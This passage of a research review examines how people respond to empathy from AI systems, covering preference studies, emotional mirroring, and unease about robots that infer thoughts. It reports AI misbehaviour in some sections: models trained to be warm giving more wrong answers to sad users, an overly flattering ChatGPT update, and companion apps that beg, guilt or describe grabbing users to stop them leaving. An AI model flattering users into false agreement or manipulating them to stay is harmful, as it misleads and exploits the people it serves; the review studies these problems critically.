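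Most people wanted the AI in the first of these experiments (69.6%), the second (63.2%) and an earlier survey (75.5%), the reverse of Wenger and colleagues' result. Shi and colleagues suggest that a live conversation makes people think more about being judged than a single written reply does. People who chose the AI expected a human to be much more judgemental, by 1.93 points on a seven-point scale, but only slightly more supportive. Those who chose a human expected no difference in judgement and much more support from the human, by 2.24 points.

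Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher than those who got a human, and were 1.22 points more satisfied. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got an AI did not report significantly more empathy, enjoyment or wish to continue than those who got a human. They were about half a point more satisfied, though, so the "only" in the paper's title is slightly too strong. Even people who had not wanted the AI found it about as good as a stranger, which lends some support to Joshua Wenger's suggestion in Penn State's interview that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available.

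Shi and colleagues had a language model score the AI's messages for empathy, and the scores were the same whether or not people had chosen the AI. This suggests that people interpreted similar messages differently. But the researchers randomised only which partner people got, and people who choose an AI already think better of it, so the experiments cannot show that having a choice improves the support.

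Existing beliefs about AI are a more likely explanation than disappointment at not getting one's choice. If disappointment were the main cause, people who wanted an AI but got a human should have rated the human lower than those who wanted a human and got one. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

The human listeners were also easy to outdo, since they wrote about 15 words per message while the AI wrote about 57. Comparing the AI with a therapist, or with a friend who knows the whole story, would be a different test.

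### How one conversation changes the next choice

Among people who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that past experience influences later choices.

Talking to a human seems to have changed people's preferences more than talking to an AI did. Based on the published group sizes, about 68% of the people assigned to an AI had initially wanted one, and that share rose by only about two percentage points. Among people assigned to a human, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. They found their partner much less judgemental than they had expected, by 1.23 points on average, but no more supportive. Five minutes with a stranger evidently removed some of the fear of being judged that had made the AI attractive.

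Talking to an AI raised people's opinion of its emotional support, which they rated on average 1.07 points higher than they had expected. People who had wanted a human rated the AI's support about as highly as those who had wanted an AI expected to rate it beforehand.

Longer use had a clearer effect on preferences. In a study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could name both an AI and a human.

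| Daily topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preferences shifted towards AI when people could discuss personal matters with it, and hardly changed otherwise. Humans remained the more popular choice in every group. The study excluded or lost more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled. It also measured stated preferences, so it does not show whether anyone confided less in friends.

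### Authenticity, effort, attention and distrust

Anat Perry, who led the research with Rubin, argues that chatbots can express understanding and concern but can only pretend to share feelings, because they have no experiences of their own. On this view, people choose humans because they want authentic empathy. The label experiments fit this explanation well, since labelling a reply as AI lowers its ratings only a little when the reply shows understanding, but more when it claims to feel something. Many users also believe that AI doesn't share their feelings or care about them.

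If people distrusted AI in general, the label should instead lower every kind of rating, and there is some evidence for this too. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that an AI label reduced the perceived reliability (d = 0.28) and empathy (d = 0.27) of medical advice about equally, but did not make the advice seem harder to understand. Distrust may therefore explain a good part of the label effect in medicine, where a mistake could harm the patient. It explains less of Rubin and colleagues' results, because people who simply distrusted AI should also have rated its understanding lower.

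Perry has also proposed that empathy matters because it takes effort, which signals that the other person is important. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' studies thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale in the second study. They may have judged the replies as if a person had written them, since a long, careful message normally takes time. Replies that seemed to take more effort were rated as more empathic, especially when they came from humans. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort was associated with an empathy rating 1.00 points higher for human replies and 0.59 points higher for AI replies.

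Effort could therefore help explain why the AI's replies scored so well. It explains less convincingly why people avoid the AI, unless they expect little effort from it before they read anything. A better test would show everyone the same reply, telling some people that a human spent one minute on it and others that a human spent twenty.

People may also value a human listener's attention in itself, because a person has only so much of it and could have given it to someone else. The best evidence is that some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait for a human to read about their experience even though they would get no reply, so good writing or sincere wording could not have attracted them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says only that "some" participants did this, so it is unclear how common this wish is.

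The label experiments cannot fully separate the effects of authenticity, effort and attention, because telling people that a human wrote a reply implies all three. Involving a human may not be enough to make AI advice seem empathic. Reis and colleagues found that advice attributed to a human working with AI seemed about as unempathic as advice attributed to AI alone.

Human attention also has a drawback, because the listener may judge the person speaking. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) had 600 people imagine that a supervisor had been rude to them, then played everyone the same recorded message of support. People who believed it came from an AI were less afraid of being judged than those who believed it came from a coworker (3.00 against 3.45 out of five), and less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). The researchers found similar differences when the human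 was a stranger from a support hotline. They collected these data in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, but the results match the reasons Shi and colleagues' participants had for choosing an AI.

Low expectations may also raise AI's ratings. In a 2025 survey of 199 people by Raveendhran and Foulk, expectations of empathy averaged 6.41 out of seven for humans and 2.69 for AI. In their later experiments, people felt that the AI had exceeded their expectations more than human supporters had, so they considered its support more effective. Human-like customer service bots had the opposite problem, because a name and a picture raised expectations that the bots could not meet.

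### What this means for an AI that users know is an AI

An assistant that is open about being an AI has more to gain from showing that it understands the user than from saying it has feelings. If an office worker has been struggling with a formula since six, the assistant could say, "You've been at this since six, so here's the quickest fix." This shows that it took in what the user said. The reply loses little of its effect if the user remembers that a machine wrote it, whereas the effect of "I feel bad for you" depends much more on who says it.

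The evidence on expressions of concern is less clear. Rubin and colleagues found that people rate them lower when they are labelled as coming from AI, while Festor and colleagues' evidence for such a drop fell just short of their threshold. An assistant can avoid part of this problem by acting helpfully without saying that it cares, as Seitz proposed for health chatbots.

A chatbot's expressions of feeling may still affect people who would rate them as inauthentic. In the 28-day study, participants whose chatbot expressed affection more often were more likely to prefer an AI for personal issues at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their initial preference. The same was true of participants whose feelings the chatbot validated more often. These correlations may not be causal, because people who open up more to a chatbot also give it more occasions to respond with affection.

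## When does mirroring or validating a user's emotions seem false or manipulative?

People generally accept an AI that acknowledges their feelings, and many like it. The acknowledgement seems false when the mirroring looks mechanical or the praise is excessive, and manipulative when an emotional appeal gets in the way of something the user is trying to do. But users' suspicions don't reliably show whether a reply is false or manipulative, because some effective emotional appeals cause little resentment and a kind reply can mislead someone who doesn't object to it.

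### Four replies to one angry message

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "My manager presented my report as her own again and I'm furious. Help me write to her." The chatbot could begin its reply in at least four ways.

| Reply | Example | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the anger | "Again?! That makes me so mad!" | The chatbot is angry too |
| Naming it | "You sound furious." | The user is angry |
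| Validating it | "It makes sense to be angry when someone takes credit for your work." | The anger is reasonable |
| Answering calmly | "Here's a draft that lists the parts you wrote." | Nothing about feelings |

A chatbot can mirror a user's anger by matching it or by naming it. Matching presents the anger as the chatbot's own, while naming only repeats what the user said. A chatbot that answers calmly can still take the user's mood into account, for example by keeping insults out of a draft.

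In *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (2025), participants played the part of a voice assistant. They mostly responded neutrally to anger, sadness and fear, while their responses to happiness varied more. They may have been imitating the flat-voiced assistants they knew, so this is weak evidence about what they would want to hear from an assistant.

Companion chatbots, which present themselves as friends or partners, mirror more. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) scored the emotions in real conversations with such chatbots and found that they tended to show whichever emotion the user had just shown. The paper describes this as amplification, but the effect seems weak for anger, since a one-point rise in the user's anger score went with a rise of about 0.11 points in the chatbot's. Overall, the chatbots expressed less anger than users but more sadness. The analysis cannot show whether users liked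 this.

### What happens when researchers vary the reply

Few experiments isolate mirroring, and none of the following compares all four replies.

In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih (2026) asked 1,208 US employees to describe something at work that had made them angry and then discuss it with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. In every version, the chatbot encouraged people to see the event differently, for example by considering that a rude colleague might have personal problems. In the validating version, it also named the person's emotion, called it legitimate and claimed to share it.

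Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, those who had the validating version rated the conversation as more helpful for regulating their anger (3.82 against 3.44 out of seven). Their anger also fell further, by 1.18 points compared with 0.92. Both effects are small (d around 0.2). Validation did not significantly reduce how objective the AI seemed or increase people's wish to keep talking. Both versions did better when participants thought a human was writing, as in other studies of the AI label.

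The validating version combined naming, validating and matching emotions, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. The comparison may also have exaggerated the benefit. Asking angry people to consider the other side without acknowledging their anger can feel dismissive, and validation may have helped mainly by softening that advice. Li and Shih did not measure whether anyone found the chatbot's shared feelings false or unsettling.

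*Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of an AI counsellor's words and body language separately. Twenty people each had four short conversations in virtual reality with the counsellor, which asked moderately personal questions. In two conversations it validated their answers and reflected their feelings, and in the other two it kept to neutral, professional language. In one conversation of each kind, it also copied their smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching about two to four seconds later.

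The validating language raised the counsellor's average empathy score (the sum of 12 ratings) from 44.4 to 51.3. Copying body language had no clear effect on empathy and at most made the counsellor seem slightly more human (p = 0.052). Neither behaviour made the counsellor seem more or less eerie, though with 20 people the study could have missed all but large effects. One participant said that hearing their feelings reflected back "was surprising and felt good". Another called a head movement "a bit eerie" and "contrived". Several complained that the counsellor interrupted them, which made it seem inattentive even when its words were sympathetic.

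Covertly copying someone's writing style may not help. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. In the adaptive version, software analysed small words, such as pronouns and prepositions, in the user's last five messages and used them to set the chatbot's tone. The other version stayed friendly and moderately formal throughout. People found the fixed style more satisfying, more personal and, surprisingly, better adapted to them (4.14 against 3.74 out of five). The difference in trust narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

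Brandt and Wang suggest that a shifting style makes a chatbot seem incoherent, but they did not test this directly. On average, the adaptive chatbot matched users' wording no more closely than the fixed one did, so people may simply have preferred the friendly, moderately formal tone. The study also examined style, not emotion.

Users may be more receptive to mirroring that they can see or have asked for. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of real conversations about emotional matters, ten participants liked it when the AI adopted their words and manner, such as answering "lol" with "LOL" or calling them "mate". One had asked it to talk more conversationally.

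Other tests cannot settle the matter because of their design. In the trial described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers told the "engaging" voice to reflect the user's emotions, but also to express its own feelings openly and to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", so the trial cannot isolate the effect of mirroring. *Sympatheia* (2026) evaluates a voice assistant that adapts to emotion, but its raters were told to reserve high scores for replies that specifically acknowledged the user's feelings. A high score therefore shows that the assistant acknowledged those feelings, not that people prefer such replies.

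### How validation turns into agreement

A chatbot can validate a feeling without agreeing with the belief behind it. This distinction matters because the chatbot usually has only the user's account of the situation.

In the invented example, an AI that replies "It makes sense to be angry if she took credit for your work" validates the user's anger without assuming the accusation is true. Replying "She stole your work" endorses the accusation, and "Copy in the whole department" endorses a plan that depends on it being true. A furious user might welcome all three replies, but could lose their job by following the last one if the manager had credited them on a slide they never saw.

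Validation becomes sycophancy when a chatbot accepts a user's accusation or plan just to please them. Li and Shih's chatbot accepted people's anger but questioned their angry interpretation of events. Its modest success therefore supports validating users' feelings, but not taking their side.

### Warmer models made more mistakes

Warmth and agreement may be harder to separate in training than in theory. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations with people to make them warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained GPT-4o and four smaller models with publicly available weights on the rewritten replies.

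They tested the models before and after on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After the training, errors rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia and 8.6 on medical questions, and by about 7.4 points on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.)

The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the same questions. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and say they think it is London. The gap between the warm and original models depended on what the user had added.

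| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.8 |
| With admiration or deference towards the AI | 5.2 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a false belief | 11.0 |
| With a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, so emotion in general does not explain the result for sadness. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths for a struggling friend, and the models may have learned this habit from human writing. Sad users are also the most likely to want a warm reply.

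Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. Two models trained the same way on cold, direct replies did about as well as the originals, or better. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on the knowledge test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length barely changed the result. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without any training, also increased errors, though less consistently.

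The models are now old, and the experiment attached feelings to quiz questions in a way that few users would. It had no human participants, so it does not show how many people would have believed the wrong answers. It does show that making a model kinder can make it more likely to tell sad people what they want to hear, even if its results on the usual tests do not change.

### Too flattering in April, too cold in August

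On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it the following week, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the new replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and admitted that they could unsettle or distress users. It said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a later postmortem, OpenAI concluded that it should test for personality problems as it would for any safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025).

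The complaints and the ratings may have come from the same people. A user can enjoy being told that a question is brilliant, click the thumbs-up, and be tired of compliments by the end of the week. Street's warning about training on momentary preferences applies here.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained of the opposite fault, that it felt too cold, and the company made it warmer, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI introduces user controls for ChatGPT tone and enthusiasm*. Business Today's *OpenAI lets users fine-tune ChatGPT’s enthusiasm and tone* (2025) reports that the company added preset styles such as Professional, Candid and Quirky in November. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that it announced separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji on 19 December, when some users were already complaining about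 the tone of GPT-5.2.

Since then, OpenAI has changed models several times while giving users more control over tone. In July 2026, it raised the limit on custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT how to behave, from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for paying and education users (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). The same month, it promoted a new fallback model partly for calibrating its tone better. In October, it began moving ordinary chats to GPT-6.

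These episodes are good evidence that both tastes exist, but not of how common either is. People content with a chatbot's tone rarely complain, and the complaints about GPT-5 may have come largely from people who were used to GPT-4o.

### What a warmth setting can and cannot fix

Settings do accommodate differences in taste. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, and it acknowledged that no single default could suit them all. Users who turn up the warmth also know why the replies have become friendlier, which they wouldn't know with covert style matching.

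These controls are harder to fit to different tasks. According to OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a choice applies to the current chat and to new ones. But Suh and colleagues' participants wanted more empathy for a personal problem than for an information task. A user who wants comfort after a breakup and a plain answer about a spreadsheet would have to change the setting or tell ChatGPT what they want each time.

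OpenAI's help page also presents ChatGPT's warmth controls as a matter of style, promising "the same capabilities" with a different "vibe". Ibrahim and colleagues' results are a reason to check that promise, although they did not test ChatGPT's setting, which may not increase errors. However, OpenAI's own sample replies to a request for interview tips differ in substance. The warmer reply opens with "You've got this" and omits the more neutral reply's advice to research the company and confirm the logistics.

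Users may therefore choose settings that mislead them. Someone who selects more warmth is asking for kindness, not false agreement, but cannot easily tell whether they are getting both. With custom instructions, a user can request agreement directly by writing "always take my side". OpenAI says it will give users control "to the extent that it is safe and feasible", but this does not specify how much agreement is too much.

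Adults should arguably be free to choose how warm a chatbot is, as they choose their friends and newspapers. They can also ask it for blunt criticism, and may know better than OpenAI what helps them through a bad week. This argument is strongest when people know what they are giving up, so a warmth control would be easier to defend if it came with measured error rates. The argument is weaker for adolescents, especially since those who preferred a chatbot that professed feelings in Kim and colleagues' study also reported more stress and anxiety.

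For now, users who suspect that their instructions have swayed an answer can do a rough check by asking the question again in one of ChatGPT's temporary chats, which ignore memory and custom instructions by default. This doesn't help if the model is too agreeable to begin with.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Emotional appeals can also serve the company's interests over the user's. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, ending each with a farewell. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none, so companion chatbots evidently don't have to use these tactics.

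The audit does not show why the other apps behaved this way. Their owners may have encouraged the behaviour because they earn more when people stay longer, or the models may have learned it from clingy lovers in fiction and role-play.

To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate vignette experiment, 1,137 people read either one of the manipulative replies or a curter plain farewell and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

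| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra time | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Objects that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |
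| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |

Every tactic kept people talking longer than a plain goodbye did, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The hint made them curious. Anger explained part of the extra writing, as some people stayed to tell Jessie off. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite. One told Jessie, "Sorry that's a little creepy". About a third reacted negatively to the grabbed arm, compared with 4% for the hint.

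In a further experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect does not depend on a long relationship. The delays were short, and the participants were paid and did not know Jessie. People with a real attachment to a companion might find begging harder to resist or more hurtful.

### Feeling manipulated and being manipulated

One workable definition of manipulation is influence that steers someone away from what they are trying to do by exploiting an emotion or a gap in their knowledge instead of offering a reason. Begging and grabbing fit this definition, and people reacted to them as manipulative.

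The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say also fits the definition, but few people held it against the app. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people don't notice such tactics. Their ratings point to a slightly different explanation, because people who read the hint did find it more manipulative than a plain goodbye but were no more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would have no reason to stop using the hint.

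People can also feel manipulated when nobody is acting against their interests. The unhappy customers in the University of South Florida's experiments resented a chatbot for acknowledging their frustration, even though this did not stop them from getting help. Sympathy after a failed task can seem manipulative too.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) takes a stricter view. It argues that mirroring is good only when it is genuine, so a chatbot that displays empathy creates a false relationship of trust. It also argues that telling users they are talking to an AI does not necessarily protect them. The experiment with Jessie supports this second point, since many participants were too polite to leave without a reply even though they knew Jessie was an AI. But the argument about genuineness is too broad. By that standard, Li and Shih's chatbot was wrong to claim feelings it may not have had,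 even though people who arrived angry left calmer.

It is better to judge an AI's expressed emotion by whether it serves the user's purpose than by whether it is genuine, but this test is easier to apply in some cases than in others. Users who say goodbye have stated what they want, so researchers can see when an app works against it. A sad user who asks about a medicine wants both comfort and the truth, and may never learn that a kind answer was wrong.

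## Why does an AI that infers thoughts and intentions unsettle people?

People find a robot that detects thoughts somewhat eerier than one that detects emotions. The main evidence is two experiments that Grundke and colleagues published in 2022. The researchers argue that people have long practice at having their emotions read and almost none at having their thoughts read. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. The experiments also used descriptions of an imaginary robot. People seem more relaxed about an AI that works out what they mean when they want it to understand them.

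### Three versions of one robot

Participants read a short text about Ellix, a social robot. In every version, Ellix had more than 100 sensors and observed people's irises, facial expressions, voices, posture and tiny head movements. The versions differed in what Ellix did with the data.

- The thought detector could tell what people think, such as which actions they wish to carry out and whether they know the answer to a question.
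- The emotion detector could tell what people feel, such as which feelings they wish to act on and whether answering a question makes them anxious.
- The plain tool was "useful as a daily-life tool", and the text mentioned no ability to analyse anyone.

None of the texts gave Ellix feelings or plans of its own, so the results don't depend on the eeriness of machines that feel.

In the first experiment, 335 US participants each read one version. They rated eeriness, their concern about human identity (for example, whether robots like this would soon dominate humans), and their general opinion of the robot from −3 (negative) to +3 (positive).

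| Version of Ellix | Readers | Eeriness (1 to 7) | Concern about human identity (1 to 7) | General opinion (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought detector | 101 | 4.01 | 3.05 | 0.12 |
| Emotion detector | 105 | 3.37 | 2.73 | 0.50 |
| Plain tool | 129 | 3.50 | 3.00 | 0.60 |

Participants found the thought-detecting robot eerier than the emotion-detecting robot (d = 0.35) and the plain tool robot (d = 0.28). The emotion detector and the tool did not differ significantly in eeriness. Concern about human identity was similar for all three robots. General opinion did not differ significantly across the three either, although a direct comparison favoured the tool over the thought detector (p = 0.03). Participants were roughly neutral even about the thought detector. A test of all three outcomes together narrowly missed significance (p = 0.081), so this experiment alone would be fairly weak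 evidence.

The second experiment strengthens the finding. It dropped the plain tool, and its 536 US participants rated the thought detector as eerier on average than the emotion detector (4.08 versus 3.38, d = 0.37, p < 0.001). But it did not repeat the questions about human identity or general opinion, so we can't tell from it whether a larger sample would have revealed differences there.

*Head and Heart* (Grundke, 2023), a doctoral dissertation that includes both experiments, reports that after the second, people who had read about the thought detector had slightly more negative attitudes to robots in general than those who had read about the emotion detector.

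### Confused readers and an unexpected personality result

The researchers excluded 39 people from the first experiment, about one in six of those who had read about a detector, because they confused the two detectors. According to Grundke, this exclusion was not in the plan the researchers registered beforehand. Excluding people after they have read the material can distort a comparison, because those who misremember one version may differ from those who misremember the other. The second experiment lost only about 3% of its participants this way and found almost the same effect, so the exclusions probably did not create it. Still, the confusion suggests that many readers did not sharply distinguish reading thoughts from reading feelings.

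The second experiment also measured six broad personality traits. The researchers expected people who scored low on honesty and humility to object most to the thought detector, since their behaviour is less likely to match their thoughts, but the data did not support this. More agreeable people found both detectors less eerie, but that link was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for general attitudes to robots.

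The difference in eeriness between the thought detector and the emotion detector varied with people's conscientiousness, which nobody had predicted. Among people one standard deviation below average in conscientiousness, the thought detector scored 1.11 points higher for eeriness than the emotion detector. Among those one standard deviation above average, the gap was only 0.16 points and could have been zero. Grundke and colleagues suggest this is because conscientious people value thinking and achievement, and see open displays of emotion as a hindrance. The interaction with conscientiousness was the only one of the six they tested that was significant (p = 0.014), and adding all six did not significantly improve the analysis, so it may well be a chance result.

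Grundke and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that apprehension about thought detection "connects most humans regardless of their personality". All the participants lived in the US, and their average score was near the middle of the scale, so many of them must have felt little unease.

### The argument from practice and control

Grundke and colleagues predicted that a machine that detects thoughts would unsettle people more than one that detects emotions, although earlier studies had found that a machine with feelings of its own is eerier than one that plans. They reasoned that people detect one another's emotions every day, and have therefore learned to control what their faces and voices show and to cope when a feeling slips out. Nobody can read another person's thoughts precisely, so people have had much less practice at controlling their thoughts or recovering when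 one escapes, which is why a Freudian slip is so embarrassing. The prediction also draws on research suggesting that people like machines better when they feel in control.

One objection is that people do read thoughts, at least roughly. A teacher can often see whether a pupil knows the answer, and a driver can guess that a pedestrian is about to cross. The text about Ellix used almost exactly these examples. But people have no experience of a mind reader that is nearly always right.

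People arguably also have more control over their thoughts than over their emotions, since keeping an opinion quiet is easier than hiding a blush. But this control depends on nobody else having access to those thoughts. Someone used to hiding nerves can at least try to look calm around Ellix, whereas someone who relies on saying nothing has no other way to keep a thought private from it. The argument is plausible once this difference is included.

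Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, because participants did not rate how familiar the robot's ability seemed or how much control they would have over it. Researchers could give some readers a version of Ellix they can switch off, or one that shows its conclusions and lets them delete any they dislike. If control is the reason, the gap between the detectors should shrink.

### Threatened uniqueness

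People may instead dislike such machines for intruding on something they consider uniquely human. *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind* (Stein and Ohler, 2017) proposes that empathy and social understanding are especially important to people's sense of being distinct from machines. In the study, participants met digital characters in virtual reality. According to Inverse's *Researchers Discover an Uncanny Valley of the Mind*, some were told that a human controlled the character, either improvising or delivering prepared lines, and others that it was an AI, either choosing its own lines or following a script. Participants showed an aversion to computers that seemed emotionally aware.

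This supports the idea that social understanding can be unsettling when it comes from a machine. But an AI that chooses its own sympathetic words seems both to have a mind and to understand other minds, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. The Ellix experiments separate them more clearly.

*Social robots with a theory of mind (ToM)* (2020) describes another experiment, which Kang and Sundar presented in 2019. Participants read about a past user who made a sarcastic remark to a robot called Pepper, which recognised the sarcasm, misunderstood it or made a neutral comment. Grundke and colleagues summarise the result as participants rating the robot more negatively when it understood. The paper's abstract reports more specifically that men reacted more negatively than women when Pepper recognised the sarcasm, and expected to enjoy its company less. This is weak evidence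 of a general aversion to being understood, especially as participants were reading about someone else's remark.

The experiment also presented Pepper as either a member of the participant's own group or an outsider. People felt closer to the robot when it was presented as an insider, but it also threatened their sense of uniqueness more. Making a robot seem like a member of the user's group may therefore be a poor way to reduce this unease.

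Understanding sarcasm is also hard to classify as either reading thoughts or reading emotions. To understand "great, another meeting", a listener has to work out that the speaker means the opposite and is annoyed. Kang and Sundar treated this as reading emotions, but it could equally count as reading thoughts. Real systems will often do both, which limits how far the contrast between the two versions of Ellix applies to them.

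Participants were not significantly more concerned about human identity after reading about the thought detector, and their average was almost the same as for the plain tool (3.05 and 3.00). They should have been more concerned if threatened uniqueness explained the detector's eeriness. The difference from the emotion detector was about d = 0.2, and an experiment with roughly 100 people per version would miss an effect that small about 70% of the time. The result therefore counts against uniqueness as the main explanation but doesn't rule it out as a minor one.

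In a laboratory study by Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), *Stay back, clever thing!*, 125 people met a virtual reality character that they took to be a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Participants' control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and those who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. These correlations do not show that having their personality analysed made participants feel threatened. The researchers also linked control to immediate physical safety, but a participant could feel physically safe and still worry about what the system had found out.

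### Sensors, telepathy and what happens to the results

The descriptions of Ellix may have been unsettling simply because they describe a machine that watches people closely. Surveillance alone can't explain why the thought detector was eerier than the other two, because all three had the same sensors. But it may explain why the plain tool scored as high as 3.50, since a robot that studies people's eyes for no stated reason is a poor example of a harmless tool. In the 2024 experiments by Grundke and colleagues, the version that only followed instructions averaged 2.40 among US participants. This comparison is only suggestive because the texts and samples differed.

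Grundke and colleagues concluded from the first experiment that people considered the emotion detector as harmless as a simple tool. A more cautious conclusion is that people found it about as eerie as a machine that watches them without explanation. Comparing it with a robot without such sensors might show that emotion detection is also unsettling.

The text's title called Ellix "a robot that can read your thoughts", which may also have made readers think of telepathy. The emotion version's title had the same form but described a much more ordinary ability. In 2022, the researchers called mind detection by robots "an imminent reality", but two years later the same three described the abilities in these experiments as hypothetical and unlikely to come into use soon. Participants may have had doubts too, but the effect is hard to predict, because a machine that seems impossible could remind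 people of a horror film or seem not worth worrying about.

Participants may also have been thinking about consequences. The texts did not mention who would see Ellix's conclusions, and Grundke and colleagues point out that an employer or a court could use such information against someone. A high eeriness rating could therefore reflect a sense that the machine is unnatural or a fear of something concrete, such as losing a job. Limits on who receives the results might reassure someone worried about an employer, but would do little for someone who dislikes the idea of a machine knowing their thoughts. Grundke and colleagues recommend complete openness about what a system can detect and a ban on passing its conclusions to others, but they did not test whether either would reduce the unease.

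Losing control over what others can find out seems to best explain why people found the thought detector eerier than the other detector. This explanation doesn't require any extra concern about human identity. Threatened uniqueness seems more relevant to machines that show social understanding in conversation, like the characters in Stein and Ohler's study. The evidence for both explanations is indirect.

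### A guessing game with a real system

People reacted more calmly in a study that used a working system. In *A Study of Comfortability between Interactive AI and Human* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), 13 people at the University of Washington played a guessing game. Each participant sat in front of five pairs of objects, such as a piece of bread and a knife, and mimed using one tool on camera. An AI or a person elsewhere then guessed the tool, and the answer appeared on a laptop. Participants did this four times with different tools.

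Afterwards, participants rated their comfort during the experiment at 4.2 on average and their concern about AI that can predict people's thoughts at 2.6, both on scales from 0 to 5. The only person who reported low comfort had misunderstood the scale.

The game provides little evidence about how people react when an AI infers their private thoughts, because the players wanted the AI to guess correctly. Someone miming a marker pen is trying to communicate, as is someone typing a request to a chatbot. A thought is private when a person has chosen not to communicate it, and the game involved no such thoughts. It also had only five possible answers, none of them embarrassing, and a wrong guess had no consequences.

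The AI was not very threatening either. It was right 64% of the time, compared with 89% for the human observers, and participants thought it responded more slowly. In 61.5% of cases, participants correctly guessed whether an AI or a human had answered, mostly by treating slow or wrong answers as signs of an AI. A system that outperformed the human observers might have made participants less comfortable.

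The sample was also unusual, since about 62% of the participants had a background in robotics and 69% worked with AI regularly. They knew roughly how such a system works and what it cannot do. Even so, some worried about AI outside the laboratory, mostly about tracking and data security. One said that AI "gives me the feeling i am being watched all the time".

Wang and colleagues conclude that people are comfortable with such systems as long as they have control and their data stays private. The experiment did not vary control or privacy, so their conclusion rests on what participants said they wanted from AI in general. The comfort score came from a question about the whole session, which included a friendly briefing and a practice round.

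The concern score is more relevant than the comfort score. Wang and colleagues call the concern minor, but 2.6 is slightly above the middle of the scale. The thought-detecting Ellix scored 4.08 for eeriness on a scale from 1 to 7, which is also just above the middle. Concern and eeriness are different feelings, and 13 people are too few for a precise comparison, but the two studies disagree less than the comfort score suggests. People can be comfortable while an AI guesses which tool they are miming and still have reservations about an AI that could guess anything.

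### Does familiarity weaken the effect?

Grundke and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed. Since then, many people have become used to software that works out what they meant from a badly worded request. If thought detection is eerie mainly because it is unfamiliar, people who use language models every day should mind it less. But daily use might not help if people are uneasy about losing control over what others can find out. It could even increase their discomfort as they learn how much a system can infer from a few remarks.

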